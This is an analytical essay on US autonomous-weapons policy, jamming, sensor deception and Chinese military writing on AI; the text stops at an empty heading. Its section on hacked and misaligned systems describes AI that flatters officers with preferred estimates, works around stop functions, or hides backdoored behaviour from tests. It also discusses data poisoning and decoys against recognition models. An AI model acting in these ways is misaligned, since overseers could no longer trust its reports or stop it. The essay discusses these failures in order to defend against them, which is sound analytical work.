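| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The heads of policy and acquisition, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The heads of policy and research before development; the heads of policy and acquisition before fielding; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs both times |
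| When an approved weapon needs a new review | No specific rule | When a modified version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures |
| Which defensive weapons are exempt | Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles, and don't select people as targets | Supervised weapons that defend bases with personnel, crewed vehicles or deployed uncrewed ones, and select only objects as targets |
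| Who can request a waiver | The three approving officials | Any one of the four approving officials |

Before development, the officials check that the design deals with possible failures and that there are plans to test the weapon against enemy action. Before fielding, they check the test results, security measures, training and monitoring arrangements.

The rule about expected countermeasures is new. Suppose officials have approved an autonomous drone for use against an enemy that hides its tanks under nets, and the army later changes the drone's software for a war in which it expects heated dummy tanks. If the difference is substantial, the new version needs another review. But the rule covers modified versions of a weapon, so if an enemy invents a new trick against an unmodified drone, the armed services may have to retest the drone, but the rule doesn't clearly require senior officials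 to review it again.

The exemption for defensive weapons covers guns such as the Phalanx, which may have to fire without waiting for approval. The Department of Defense also exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. In 2012 it gave some forms of electronic attack as an example, so a machine that selects its own jamming targets may not need senior approval.

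The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably matters more here. It covers "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch, if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the intended targets are in view when the seeker switches on. An enemy can still fool such a missile by placing a decoy in its view. The missile must pass the ordinary tests, but the directive does not require a senior official to review it.

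The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the separate requirement to test the weapon still applies. The 2012 version of the directive expressly barred waiving a weapon's legal review. The Department of Defense left that restriction out of the waiver clause in 2023, though another clause still requires legal reviews.

### The 2026 order to update the directive

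On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Department of Defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The order is part of *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, and a new version could change any of the rules above.

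The memorandum keeps the emphasis on design and testing. The White House wants AI systems that are reliable, robust and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum orders agencies to make sure that no adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that soldiers depend on. The same applies to the companies that supply the systems. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must also produce standard methods for testing AI and common basic security practices. But the memorandum also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI. The instruction to update the directive mentions respect for the chain of command, but not human judgment.

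A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried update could make enemy manipulation more likely. American forces depend on allies for bases and permission to fly over their territory. If an American weapon killed local civilians or allied soldiers, the host country might restrict or withdraw that access. An enemy could therefore set out to cause such an accident, since it would gain far more from this than from saving one of its tanks.

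Most tests check for a different kind of deception. A test team that measures how often a drone misses a tank could overlook an attack meant to make the drone hit a bus. Gallego asked Hegseth whether the department had assessed this danger and how it was balancing speed against it. He was concerned that the department would shorten its tests and weaken its existing safeguards, but he did not ask for a human in the loop.

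### The Senate committee's proposal

The directive is only department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write many of these requirements into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the main provisions. Autonomous weapons and military AI systems would need:

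- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or stop the system
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also write the existing review process into law and set criteria for testing, including tests against adaptive adversaries. The military would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be especially useful against deception. A spoofed drone may appear to have malfunctioned, and investigators can't tell the difference without a record of what its sensors received. Records of near misses would show which tricks enemies are trying before one succeeds.

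As written, the list goes further than the directive because it calls for supervision of every system it covers and a way to stop each one, which is close to requiring a human on the loop. This could mean that a weapon must permit supervision, or that it must remain under supervision throughout its flight. Under the stricter reading, a drone that continues its search after an enemy has jammed its link would break the law. The Arms Control Association's account doesn't settle which reading is correct. The looser one is more likely, though, because according to that account the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

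The language had support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The draft also includes parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force. A separate clause would ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

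A committee draft isn't law, and the full Senate and the House can change or remove its provisions. In *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*, Price (2026) reported in late October that Congress was considering at least some safeguards for autonomous systems, while Hegseth was pushing to adopt drones and AI faster. It is unclear whether the committee's provisions were in a final bill by early December.

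### Who does the testing

Critics of this approach can reply that a requirement to test is worth little without enough people to do the tests. Under the directive, the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons it oversees meet them, including under enemy attack. It also approves the test plans for major programmes. The Senate committee would make it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

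Such a cut would hurt tests against deception more than most other tests. Checking that a drone flies 30 kilometres requires only a drone and a test range. To find out whether an enemy can fool it, testers also need jammers, good decoys, people who know how to attack AI, and enough time to repeat the trials after each software change. When money is short, a test team can drop many of these trials and still report that the weapon works.

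The cut was a request, and Congress decides the office's budget. The armed services also do some of the testing, because the Department of Defense requires them to test every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not the office oversees it. They could keep testing without the office, but they also want the weapons, so they have less reason than an outside office to look hard for ways to fool them. The new test methods that the White House ordered might make up for some of the loss, if the Pentagon pays for enough people to use them.

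## The view that jamming makes more autonomy necessary

An enemy can make a drone that needs an operator's approval fail by jamming its radio link, even if the drone's recognition model has passed every test. Some officers and analysts conclude that the link is the easiest part to attack, and that a weapon that depends on it is therefore less secure than one that doesn't.

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking American officer, told an air force conference on 16 September to expect American forces to be "jammed across the spectrum", hunted by autonomous systems and tracked in real time (Harper 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*). He gave the example of small drones in Ukraine that use AI vision to keep heading for their targets after they lose GPS or the link to their operators. In April he had called autonomous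 weapons a "key and essential part" of future American warfare (Defense One 2026, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*).

Caine's example involves little autonomy if a person has already chosen the target, because the drone then performs only terminal guidance and does not decide whom to attack. Other advocates want weapons that can choose targets too.

### Why the link is the weak point

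In *Letting Go of the Loop* (2018), a paper for the US Naval War College, Major John Heins of the US Air Force argues that a control channel lets an enemy track the weapon, jam the channel or hack it. A war against a strong opponent will almost certainly include a fight over the radio spectrum, and Heins considers constant human control incompatible with such a fight.

Jamming is also easier for the enemy than deception. To use adversarial patterns, the enemy must understand the recognition model and apply a pattern to every vehicle. Jamming takes only a transmitter on the right frequencies, and it works against every drone in range that listens on them, whatever software the drone runs.

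Keeping a drone's link to a human operator doesn't remove the risk of deception. A remotely operated drone has the same camera as an autonomous one and often the same recognition model, so the enemy can attack those parts as well as the link. The link is an extra weakness, but it allows for an operator who may notice an error.

Hills, distance and the curvature of the Earth can also break the link, even without enemy interference. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call this "tether" the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Operating through the link also requires several people. Bondar and Mande count three to six for a typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine.

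Engineers can make links harder to jam, but in *Bring on the unstoppable rise of thinking war machines* (2024), Clayton Swope, also of CSIS, doubts that this will ever solve the problem permanently. Swope describes a contest in which a technique that works one week may be obsolete the next. A commander therefore can't be sure of human control from one mission to the next, even with good equipment. Remotely operated machines stop working when they lose contact, unlike soldiers, who can go on fighting without headquarters.

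Swope adds that an enemy with autonomous weapons has more reason to jam. An army whose drones depend on radio has to leave some frequencies clear for them, but one whose drones need no radio can jam nearly everything. If only one side keeps a human in the loop, the other can jam the radio links that side relies on with little harm to its own operations.

### What a weapon should do without its link

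People who accept this argument still disagree about how much a weapon that has lost contact with its operators should decide. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute proposes limited autonomy based on the army's idea of "commander's intent", a statement of the result a commander wants and the key tasks needed to reach it. Subordinates follow this statement when they lose contact.

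Corbett imagines a unit searching for enemy equipment with small drones. Before launch, the crew loads a ranked list of targets and the areas where they may be. When the enemy jams the link, each drone does the following:

1. It flies to the listed areas in turn, using motion sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings if GPS is also down.
2. It scans the video for anything on the list and calculates the object's coordinates.
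3. It flies back towards its operator until the link returns, and sends the location.

People then decide whether to order artillery fire. Corbett says no single military drone yet combines all the necessary abilities. He also admits that the drone's message would probably lead to a strike, even though the drone never fires. The person ordering the fire relies on the evidence the drone provides, and has little chance of spotting a dummy tank if it sends just a label and a grid reference.

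The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, worked on the same problem for larger aircraft. Its *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, or CODE, was a programme to write software that would help existing uncrewed aircraft cope with limited bandwidth and broken communications. Previously, an aircraft that lost its link went back to its last programmed mission (DARPA, 2019). With CODE, a group of aircraft could share information and respond together to new targets or threats.

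DARPA (2018) reported a three-week series of tests in which up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft stood in for strike aircraft. After a human mission commander gave them objectives, the aircraft worked together through long periods without communications or GPS. However, a lost signal is easier to handle than a false one.

Swope and Heins go further and would let a weapon choose and attack targets by itself. Swope favours weapons with two modes, one with a human in the loop and one fully autonomous, so that commanders use full autonomy only where conditions justify it. His example is Bullfrog, an American gun system that uses AI to identify and shoot down drones.

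Heins compares an autonomous weapon to a junior officer who acts on a superior's intent when there is no time or way to ask. He wants the military to build trust in such weapons gradually, starting with defensive ones, and to test them by watching how they behave, because inspecting the code won't reveal everything a learning system might do. Yet he also recommends that the United States support an international ban on offensive autonomous weapons, while preparing its forces in case no ban comes.

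In the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023), T. X. Hammes, a research fellow at the US National Defense University, calls full autonomy the "logical conclusion" of the contest between drones and jammers. He points out that navies have used autonomous weapons for decades. The American Captor mine, which entered service in 1979, held a torpedo on the seabed and released it when sensors detected a designated target in range. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so naval designers have long had to do without a link. But it is much easier to tell a submarine from a civilian object than to tell a tank from the buses and trucks on a crowded road.

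"Logical conclusion" is also too strong, because autonomy isn't the only way to defeat a jammer. Corbett mentions drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio noise can't affect. Swope describes munitions that home in on jammers. A cable can snag or break, and an enemy can move or replace a jammer, but both methods let a person stay in control for longer.

### An illustrative model

A simple model shows when giving up the link pays off. The figures below are invented. Three probabilities matter:

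- j is the chance that the enemy jams the link.
- s is the chance that deception sends the machine at a wrong target.
- h is the chance that an operator with a working link catches the error and redirects the weapon to the right target.

A remote weapon needs its link throughout, and the enemy's jamming makes it useless. An autonomous weapon has no link. The chances of each result are:

| | Remote weapon | Autonomous weapon |
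|---|---|---|
| Hits the right target | (1 − j)(1 − s(1 − h)) | 1 − s |
| Hits a wrong target | (1 − j)s(1 − h) | s |
| Lost to jamming | j | 0 |

Suppose first that jamming is heavy and deception is fairly rare, with j = 0.3, s = 0.1 and h = 0.5. Then suppose that jamming is rare but the enemy is good at deception and the operators are good at catching it, with j = 0.02, s = 0.3 and h = 0.8. For 100 weapons of each kind, the average results are:

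| | Hits | Errors | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy jamming, remote | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 |
| Heavy jamming, autonomous | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Light jamming, remote | 92.1 | 5.9 | 2 |
| Light jamming, autonomous | 70 | 30 | 0 |

Under light jamming, the remote weapon gets more hits and makes fewer errors. Under heavy jamming, the autonomous weapon gets 23.5 more hits but makes 6.5 more errors, so the choice depends on how bad an error is.

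Count a hit as worth 1, an error as costing C, and a weapon lost to jamming as costing L beyond the missed hit, for example because the surviving tank goes on to destroy something else. The autonomous weapon comes out ahead if

90 − 10C > 66.5 − 3.5C − 30L

which simplifies to roughly C < 3.6 + 4.6L. If a lost weapon costs nothing extra, the remote weapon is the better choice as soon as one error outweighs 3.6 hits. If each loss costs as much as a hit is worth, the threshold rises to 8.2. A commander who would hit a plywood decoy by mistake might choose autonomy, while one who would hit a bus full of civilians probably wouldn't.

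Operators account for only part of the remote weapon's lower number of errors. With heavy jamming, 70 of the 100 remote weapons keep their link. Deception works on 7 of those, and operators catch 3.5 of the errors. The other 3 errors are avoided because the 30 jammed weapons don't hit anything.

The autonomous weapon scores more hits once j exceeds sh/(1 − s(1 − h)). This threshold is only 5.3 per cent with the first set of values for s and h, and 25.5 per cent with the second. Even moderate jamming can therefore cancel out the extra hits that a human check provides, unless deception is common and operators are good at spotting it.

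Hammes's position fits this pattern. He accepts that it was right to refuse autonomous weapons during the long American campaigns of drone strikes against individuals, when operators controlled each drone closely and analysts had days or weeks to study a target. In the model's terms, j was low, h was probably high, and the consequences of an error were severe. He thinks the war in Ukraine has changed those conditions.

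The averages don't show the risk of many weapons failing at once, which matters more for autonomous weapons because a trick that fools one machine will often fool identical ones. Heins counts uniformity as an advantage because identical machines all perform at the same level and engineers can correct them all at once. If each battle involves 100 weapons, an average of 10 errors per battle could mean 10 errors in every battle, or 100 errors in one battle out of ten and none in the others.

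### Deception of the sensors

The main objection is that autonomy replaces the risk of jamming with the risk of deception. Once a weapon no longer needs an operator, the enemy can concentrate on deceiving its sensors, and nobody is watching who might notice. Otenli (2026), in *The vulnerability of autonomous warfare systems*, points out that an enemy has good reason to attack the signals, position fixes and software that operations rely on, as well as the link. Those other targets remain when autonomy removes the need for a link.

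Critics argue on military as well as moral grounds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail but warns that its advantages carry great risk. ARI wants Congress to require a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, which it considers necessary for military effectiveness. In *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, Schwencke (2026) likewise argues that the preference for a human on the loop is not only normative.

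Advocates of autonomy concede some of its risks. Heins acknowledges that giving up the communications link means losing the "human failsafe". Swope says that autonomous weapons will make mistakes, but that people do too and can also act out of revenge. That is true, but it doesn't show that machines are as hard to deceive as people are.

A better reply is Swope's weapon with two modes, which relies on the operator when the link works and continues alone when it doesn't. Under heavy jamming, 100 of these would score 93.5 hits and make 6.5 errors, which is more hits and fewer errors than 100 purely autonomous weapons. They would score 27 more hits than 100 remote weapons and make 3 more errors.

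But this design lets the enemy decide when the human check applies. An enemy with good decoys would have a reason to jam the link to put the weapon into autonomous mode. In the second example, where deception works 30 per cent of the time, jamming every two-mode weapon would cut their hits from 93.5 to 70 and raise their errors from 6.5 to 30. Jamming every remote weapon would stop all of them, but none would hit a wrong target.

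Heins suggests keeping a passive antenna that listens for an abort code. The antenna transmits nothing, so it doesn't help the enemy track the weapon, and a short code is far harder to jam than video. Spreading each bit over a wide band, much as GPS does, strengthens the signal against noise by a factor of roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate. On a 20-megahertz channel, that factor is 4 for video at 5 million bits a second and 200,000 for a code at 100 bits a second. The code would easily overcome a jammer whose signal reaches the drone 900 times more strongly than the operator's.

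An abort code is useful if friendly troops move into the area or a ceasefire begins. It does little against deception, because an operator who receives no video can't see that the drone is diving at a bus.

Terminal guidance avoids much of this problem if the operator can choose and check the target before the jamming starts. With the first set of values for s and h, 100 such weapons would score 95 hits and 5 errors however heavily the enemy jammed the last stretch, assuming the tracking software stays locked on the target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming forces the emergence of AI drones in Ukraine"), describes drones that people still fly by hand until software takes over near the target, and considers full autonomy possible but hardly desirable militarily. But if the jamming starts before the operator has found a target, terminal guidance has nothing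 to steer towards, and the drone must either turn back or choose a target itself.

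## The view that a human check is not enough and use should be limited

Some critics accept that enemies will deceive military AI but doubt that a person approving strikes will notice the deception. Most of them want rules on which systems an army may use, what those systems may attack, or what must be proven about them before anyone buys them.

### Why a person may miss the deception

Operators often depend on the same data as the machine. In its April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI argues that neither the operator nor the system can detect poisoned training data in real time, because the model is doing what it learned to do. An operator who sees only the label "tank" can't detect the error, but one who also sees the video may still recognise that the target is a bus. ARI also repeats Alhajjar's claim that people can recognise attacks that fool algorithms. The two claims are compatible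 only if the operator has some evidence that hasn't passed through the model.

Decision-support systems leave people with less of that evidence. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes analysts who ask such a system for targets. The system combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm. An enemy could plant false posts and park dummy vehicles where satellites will photograph them. The analysts can reject a target on the list, but they may never learn of one that a poisoned model left out.

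Operators may also have little time to check. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds, and the Patriot shot the jet down. The army then kept its launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before any launch. About a week later, a battery registered a missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. According to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), the operator brought the battery to "ready" as a preparation, but it was in automatic mode, so it fired a missile, which killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

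No enemy caused either accident, but a false missile track is what a spoofer would try to create. Scharre also sees a benefit in human control, because the operators could halt the system after the two shootings, even though they had failed to prevent them. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft.

At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn made a similar point about software that recommends targets. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In her view, the person pressing the button often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation.

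The third reason is that a model can fail without warning. ARI cites Maven, an American system that finds objects in military imagery. Its developers had trained it on pictures from the Middle East. It performed poorly when American forces used it to monitor refugees in Ukraine in 2022, so the developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. A model's confidence score may stay high in such cases, as it can with adversarial examples. Maven's users had time to check and noticed the problem, but a drone operator with only a few seconds might not.

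Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security" and can cause accidents. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the right angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The example shows that a machine can outperform an expert at a routine task, but it is weaker evidence about deception, since nobody is trying to fool the aircraft's computer during the launch.

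### What the critics ask for

ARI wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps until about seven seconds. These figures come partly from a laboratory study of automated driving.

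ARI's five-second minimum looks too short, because ARI also says that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation. ARI admits that the minimum doesn't guarantee real oversight. The exemption for urgent defence would probably also cover the Patriot, although that is ARI's main example of a human check that failed.

ARI's second proposal addresses deception more directly. Before the Pentagon awards a contract, the supplier would have to show that its system is robust and that people can oversee it. A standard document would list the gaps in the training data, the known ways the system fails, and the missions it is not certified for. A commander could then see, for example, that the developers had never tested a drone's recognition model against heated dummy tanks.

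Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision-support systems. A named person would be accountable for each engagement, and operators would carefully review each target the AI generated. They also ask for more testing, including simulated "military ranges", and for systems that leave a readable record of their reasoning. They don't propose a ban. They say developers may not have tested commercial models enough for military use, including Anthropic's Claude, which is reportedly part of the Maven system.

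Human Rights Watch proposes the strictest limits. It wants to ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without "meaningful human control", and all autonomous weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons would be legal only under meaningful human control. Security is one of its reasons, along with ethics, law and accountability. It considers the Pentagon's senior reviews a poor substitute for a ban, because officials can approve a weapon or waive the review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet needed a senior review.

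If autonomous weapons were banned from targeting people, an enemy could no longer trick a drone into attacking a civilian on foot, but the drone could still mistake a bus for a tank. Limiting where the weapons may be used helps more against that error. Scharre thinks militaries could already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea, where no civilians are present and the weapon's operating time and area are tightly restricted.

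Kahn wants armed forces to adopt AI with better training, design and doctrine. Her essay supports the critics' doubts about the human check, but she doesn't ask for the limits on use that they want.

### Whether an enemy would accept the same limits

The usual reply is that limits will bind only the countries that accept them. Some of the strongest military powers have not done so. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that a UN conference in Geneva in November 2026 failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate such a treaty. The conference works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a decision.

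In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer accepts that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up while arms control is in decline, but still considers regulation imperative. The Future of Life Institute's *top myths and facts on human control of autonomous weapons* lists hacking among the serious vulnerabilities of these weapons and warns that an arms race would probably be destabilising.

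The security case for limits depends less than the humanitarian case on whether the enemy agrees to the same limits. If an enemy can turn a weapon against its owner's troops, the owner has a reason to restrict it whatever other countries do. Scharre warns of "mass fratricide", in which many identical weapons attack friendly forces at once. But this argument applies only to weapons that are easy to subvert. If an autonomous drone proves hard to fool and the enemy jams everything else, a country that gives it up loses capability and gains little security.

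### Stopping a weapon

Limits on use can fail, so a commander also needs a way to stop a weapon that goes wrong. The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* says that no responsible commander wants a weapon that can't at least be turned off. Turning off a distant weapon requires a working communications link.

An enemy can jam a stop order or send a false one. Cryptography lets the weapon detect most forgeries. The owner and the weapon share a secret key, the owner uses it to calculate a code for each order, and the weapon ignores any order whose code doesn't match. Each order also includes a number higher than the last, so the weapon can reject a genuine order that the enemy has recorded and replayed. But an enemy who extracts the key from a captured drone, or breaks into the control station, can send orders that the weapon will accept.

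Designers must also decide what the weapon does when it hears nothing:

| Design | If the enemy jams the link | If the enemy can forge orders |
|---|---|---|
| Runs until it receives a stop order | The owner can't stop it | The enemy can stop it |
| Runs only while it keeps receiving permission | It stops | The enemy can keep it running |
| Accepts no orders after launch | It runs on, and the owner can't stop it | It runs on, and the owner can't stop it |

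None of these designs gives the owner a reliable stop command that the enemy can't use or block. A weapon that ignores doubtful orders and keeps operating when it loses contact is harder for both the enemy and its owner to stop, because the owner's genuine order may arrive garbled or not at all.

Scharre distinguishes three rules for a weapon that has lost its link:

- *Fail-safe*: it attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and can't use lethal force to defend itself.
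- *Fail-dangerous*: it may also use limited lethal force in self-defence.
- *Fail-deadly*: it may attack new targets that nobody has approved.

Even under the first rule, an operator who approves a "tank", loses the link and then learns that it was a bus can't call off the attack. Under the second rule, the enemy could fake signs of an attack to make the weapon fire back.

A military could cut the communications link to a weapon so that hackers cannot use it. Scharre calls this "a strange choice". Malicious software can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB drive, and the owner would then have no way to regain control. Cutting the link therefore makes an attack somewhat less likely but potentially much more harmful.

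The harm depends on how much a weapon can do before someone stops it. Suppose a robot gun can attack 6 targets a minute and carries ammunition for 60 attacks. If it starts firing at friendly vehicles and its supervisor stops it after 2 minutes, it makes up to 12 wrong attacks. If the enemy jams the stop order, it can make 60. Loading ammunition for only 20 attacks reduces the worst case by two-thirds, and jamming cannot undo that limit. However, the gun also runs out of ammunition sooner when it is working properly.

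Physical access is another protection. Scharre notes that crews use today's supervised autonomous weapons to defend the ships, bases and vehicles they occupy. The controls are wired, and someone can disable the weapon by hand, which would be impossible with a drone 30 kilometres away.

The return of a lost link is also dangerous. In an article for the Modern War Institute, the researcher Burak Oktenli imagines an attack drone that loses its link and its satellite position and correctly holds fire. Then a clean position arrives, or the link returns for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission at once, an enemy can influence when the drone may fire by faking the recovery.

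Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately": the drone should lose permission as soon as an essential check fails, and regain it only after evidence has held steady for some time, an independent sensor agrees, or an operator gives fresh approval. Waiting alone is weak protection because a spoofer who can fake one reading can often fake the ones that follow, whereas agreement between different sensors is harder to fake.

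An enemy could respond by jamming continuously, so that no drone in the area regains permission to fire. Oktenli answers that the drone can still navigate, track targets and relay data, and may keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several onboard sensors agree. This reduces what the enemy gains from jamming but doesn't eliminate it. In a jammed area, enemy tanks and civilian buses are both safer from such a drone than from one that fires on poor evidence.

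### Hacked and misaligned systems

A weapon may also go wrong with no enemy involved if its AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list misalignment and enemy interference as separate risks, but many of their examples would look the same to an operator.

If a decision-support system keeps recommending minor targets and overlooking important ones, its developers may have rewarded it for targets that were easy to confirm, or an enemy may have poisoned its training data. If it understates civilian harm, it may have learned to give officers the estimates they prefer, or someone may have tampered with it. Ordinary tests can miss both a backdoor and a misaligned goal, because either may affect the system's behavior only in unusual conditions.

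An intruder may disable the stop function, and a misaligned system may work around it if stopping conflicts with what it learned to pursue. In either case, the software that checks whether an order is genuine can reject a real order from the owner. The stop mechanism is therefore safer in separate hardware that the AI can't alter.

Several defences work against both problems, at least in part:

| Defence | Against a hacked system | Against a misaligned system |
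|---|---|---|
| Small ammunition or fuel load | Yes | Yes |
| Timer or cut-off switch outside the AI's control | Yes, unless the intruder reaches it too | Yes |
| Realistic tests before use | Partly | Partly |
| Readable records of the system's reasoning | Partly | Partly |
| Encrypted orders and protected training data | Yes | Little |
| Better-chosen training goals | Little | Yes |

Testing helps only partly. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report research suggesting that hidden behaviour can survive even tests in which experts try to provoke it. Records of a system's reasoning help only if they faithfully show how it reached its answer.

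The cause matters more when engineers repair the system, because new encryption keys won't correct a badly chosen goal and retraining on poisoned data could bring the fault back. Until investigators know the cause, the safest response is to ground every weapon that runs the same model, if the owner can still reach them.

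## What Chinese military writers say about deceiving AI

China is a likely opponent in many American arguments about deceived weapons. In their own writing, Chinese officers and researchers worry that an enemy could fool China's AI, and they also work out how to fool an enemy's.

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized warfare". In Chinese military theory, this follows mechanization, which gave the PLA modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization, which linked them through computer networks. Intelligentization uses AI to sort the information those networks carry, speed up decisions and automate weapons. Xi Jinping, who leads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, told the PLA in 2017 to move faster towards it.

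*The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, found that Chinese authors largely agree that intelligent warfare depends on data, algorithms and computing power, though most never define the term.

### How far the writing reflects policy

China has published no strategy for military AI, as Puranen and Kukkola (2025) point out in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* Its military guidelines still define the current form of warfare as "informatized". Outsiders therefore have to work mostly from newspapers and journals.

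The most prominent outlet is the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. Its contributors include serving officers, military academy teachers and staff of the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's top research institute. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, counted 370 PLA Daily articles from 2023, apparently only those on military theory, of which 132 mentioned intelligentization.

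An article in the PLA Daily shows that its editors thought an idea fit for officers to read, but not that the PLA has adopted it. The RAND report *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) suggests that newspaper articles follow the Party's position more closely than journal papers do. Editors may also leave out weaknesses that would embarrass the Party.

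Journal authors are more candid, but they may know less. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Bresnick (2024) warns that many of them work outside the PLA and that those who know its newest systems can't write about them. Openly criticizing the PLA can also damage a career, so Bresnick treats a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the PLA lacks it. This inference is reasonable, but it could exaggerate the PLA's weaknesses, since researchers everywhere recommend more work in their own field.

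China has stated its official policy more clearly at the United Nations. In a 2018 position paper there, it showed interest in banning only lethal weapons that operate with no human control at all. Pollpeter and Kerrigan conclude that such a ban would permit most autonomous weapons.

### The weaknesses they name

Three American studies cover Chinese writing from successive periods:

| | What the researchers read | When it appeared |
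|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | 52 articles from six media outlets, 69 per cent of them from the PLA Daily | October 2017 to December 2020 |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, including 59 on obstacles to military AI | 2020 to 2022 |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals, plus news reports and officers' statements | January 2024 to July 2025 |

Pollpeter and Kerrigan sort the weaknesses into three types:

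- *Attack and destruction.* AI needs electricity, networks and command centres, and an enemy can bomb, jam or hack all of them.
- *Data.* Corrupted data leads to errors, and the inner workings of deep-learning systems are hard to interpret. Two authors call such systems "extremely vulnerable to attacks". Autonomous weapons may also fail to see through disguises.
- *Inflexibility.* A program can master the board game Go, but in war information is incomplete and reports conflict. A machine may respond badly to a weapon or tactic it hasn't met before.

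They cite only three articles, all from the PLA Daily, for the three types combined. By comparison, 34 of the 52 articles discuss teamwork between people and machines, and 11 discuss ethics. Deception of AI therefore seems to have been a minor theme in the newspapers at that time.

Writers in Bresnick's sample of journal articles describe adversarial examples, poisoned training data and tampering with algorithms. They worry that the PLA may not know when an enemy has got into its networks, and that camouflage and false targets could fool its sensors. Of the 59 papers on obstacles, 20 came from people affiliated with the PLA and 16 from the arms industry.

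China has a more acute shortage of combat data for training military models than the United States. The PLA hasn't fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some authors add that even in a war, enemy deception would make it hard to label the data correctly. For example, analysts might label a picture of a convincing dummy tank "tank", and the enemy would have corrupted the training data without hacking anything.

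By 2024 and 2025, authors were also discussing backdoors in AI systems and attacks on the power plants and computing centres that supply them. Others expected an enemy to create a new "fog of war" with fake signals, maps and videos. Wang and colleagues report that some Chinese scholars expect AI to make errors unlike any a person would make, which people checking its output may overlook because they find such errors hard to imagine. Alhajjar, who claims that people can recognise an adversarial attack, assumes that they would notice these errors.

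### Attacking the enemy's AI

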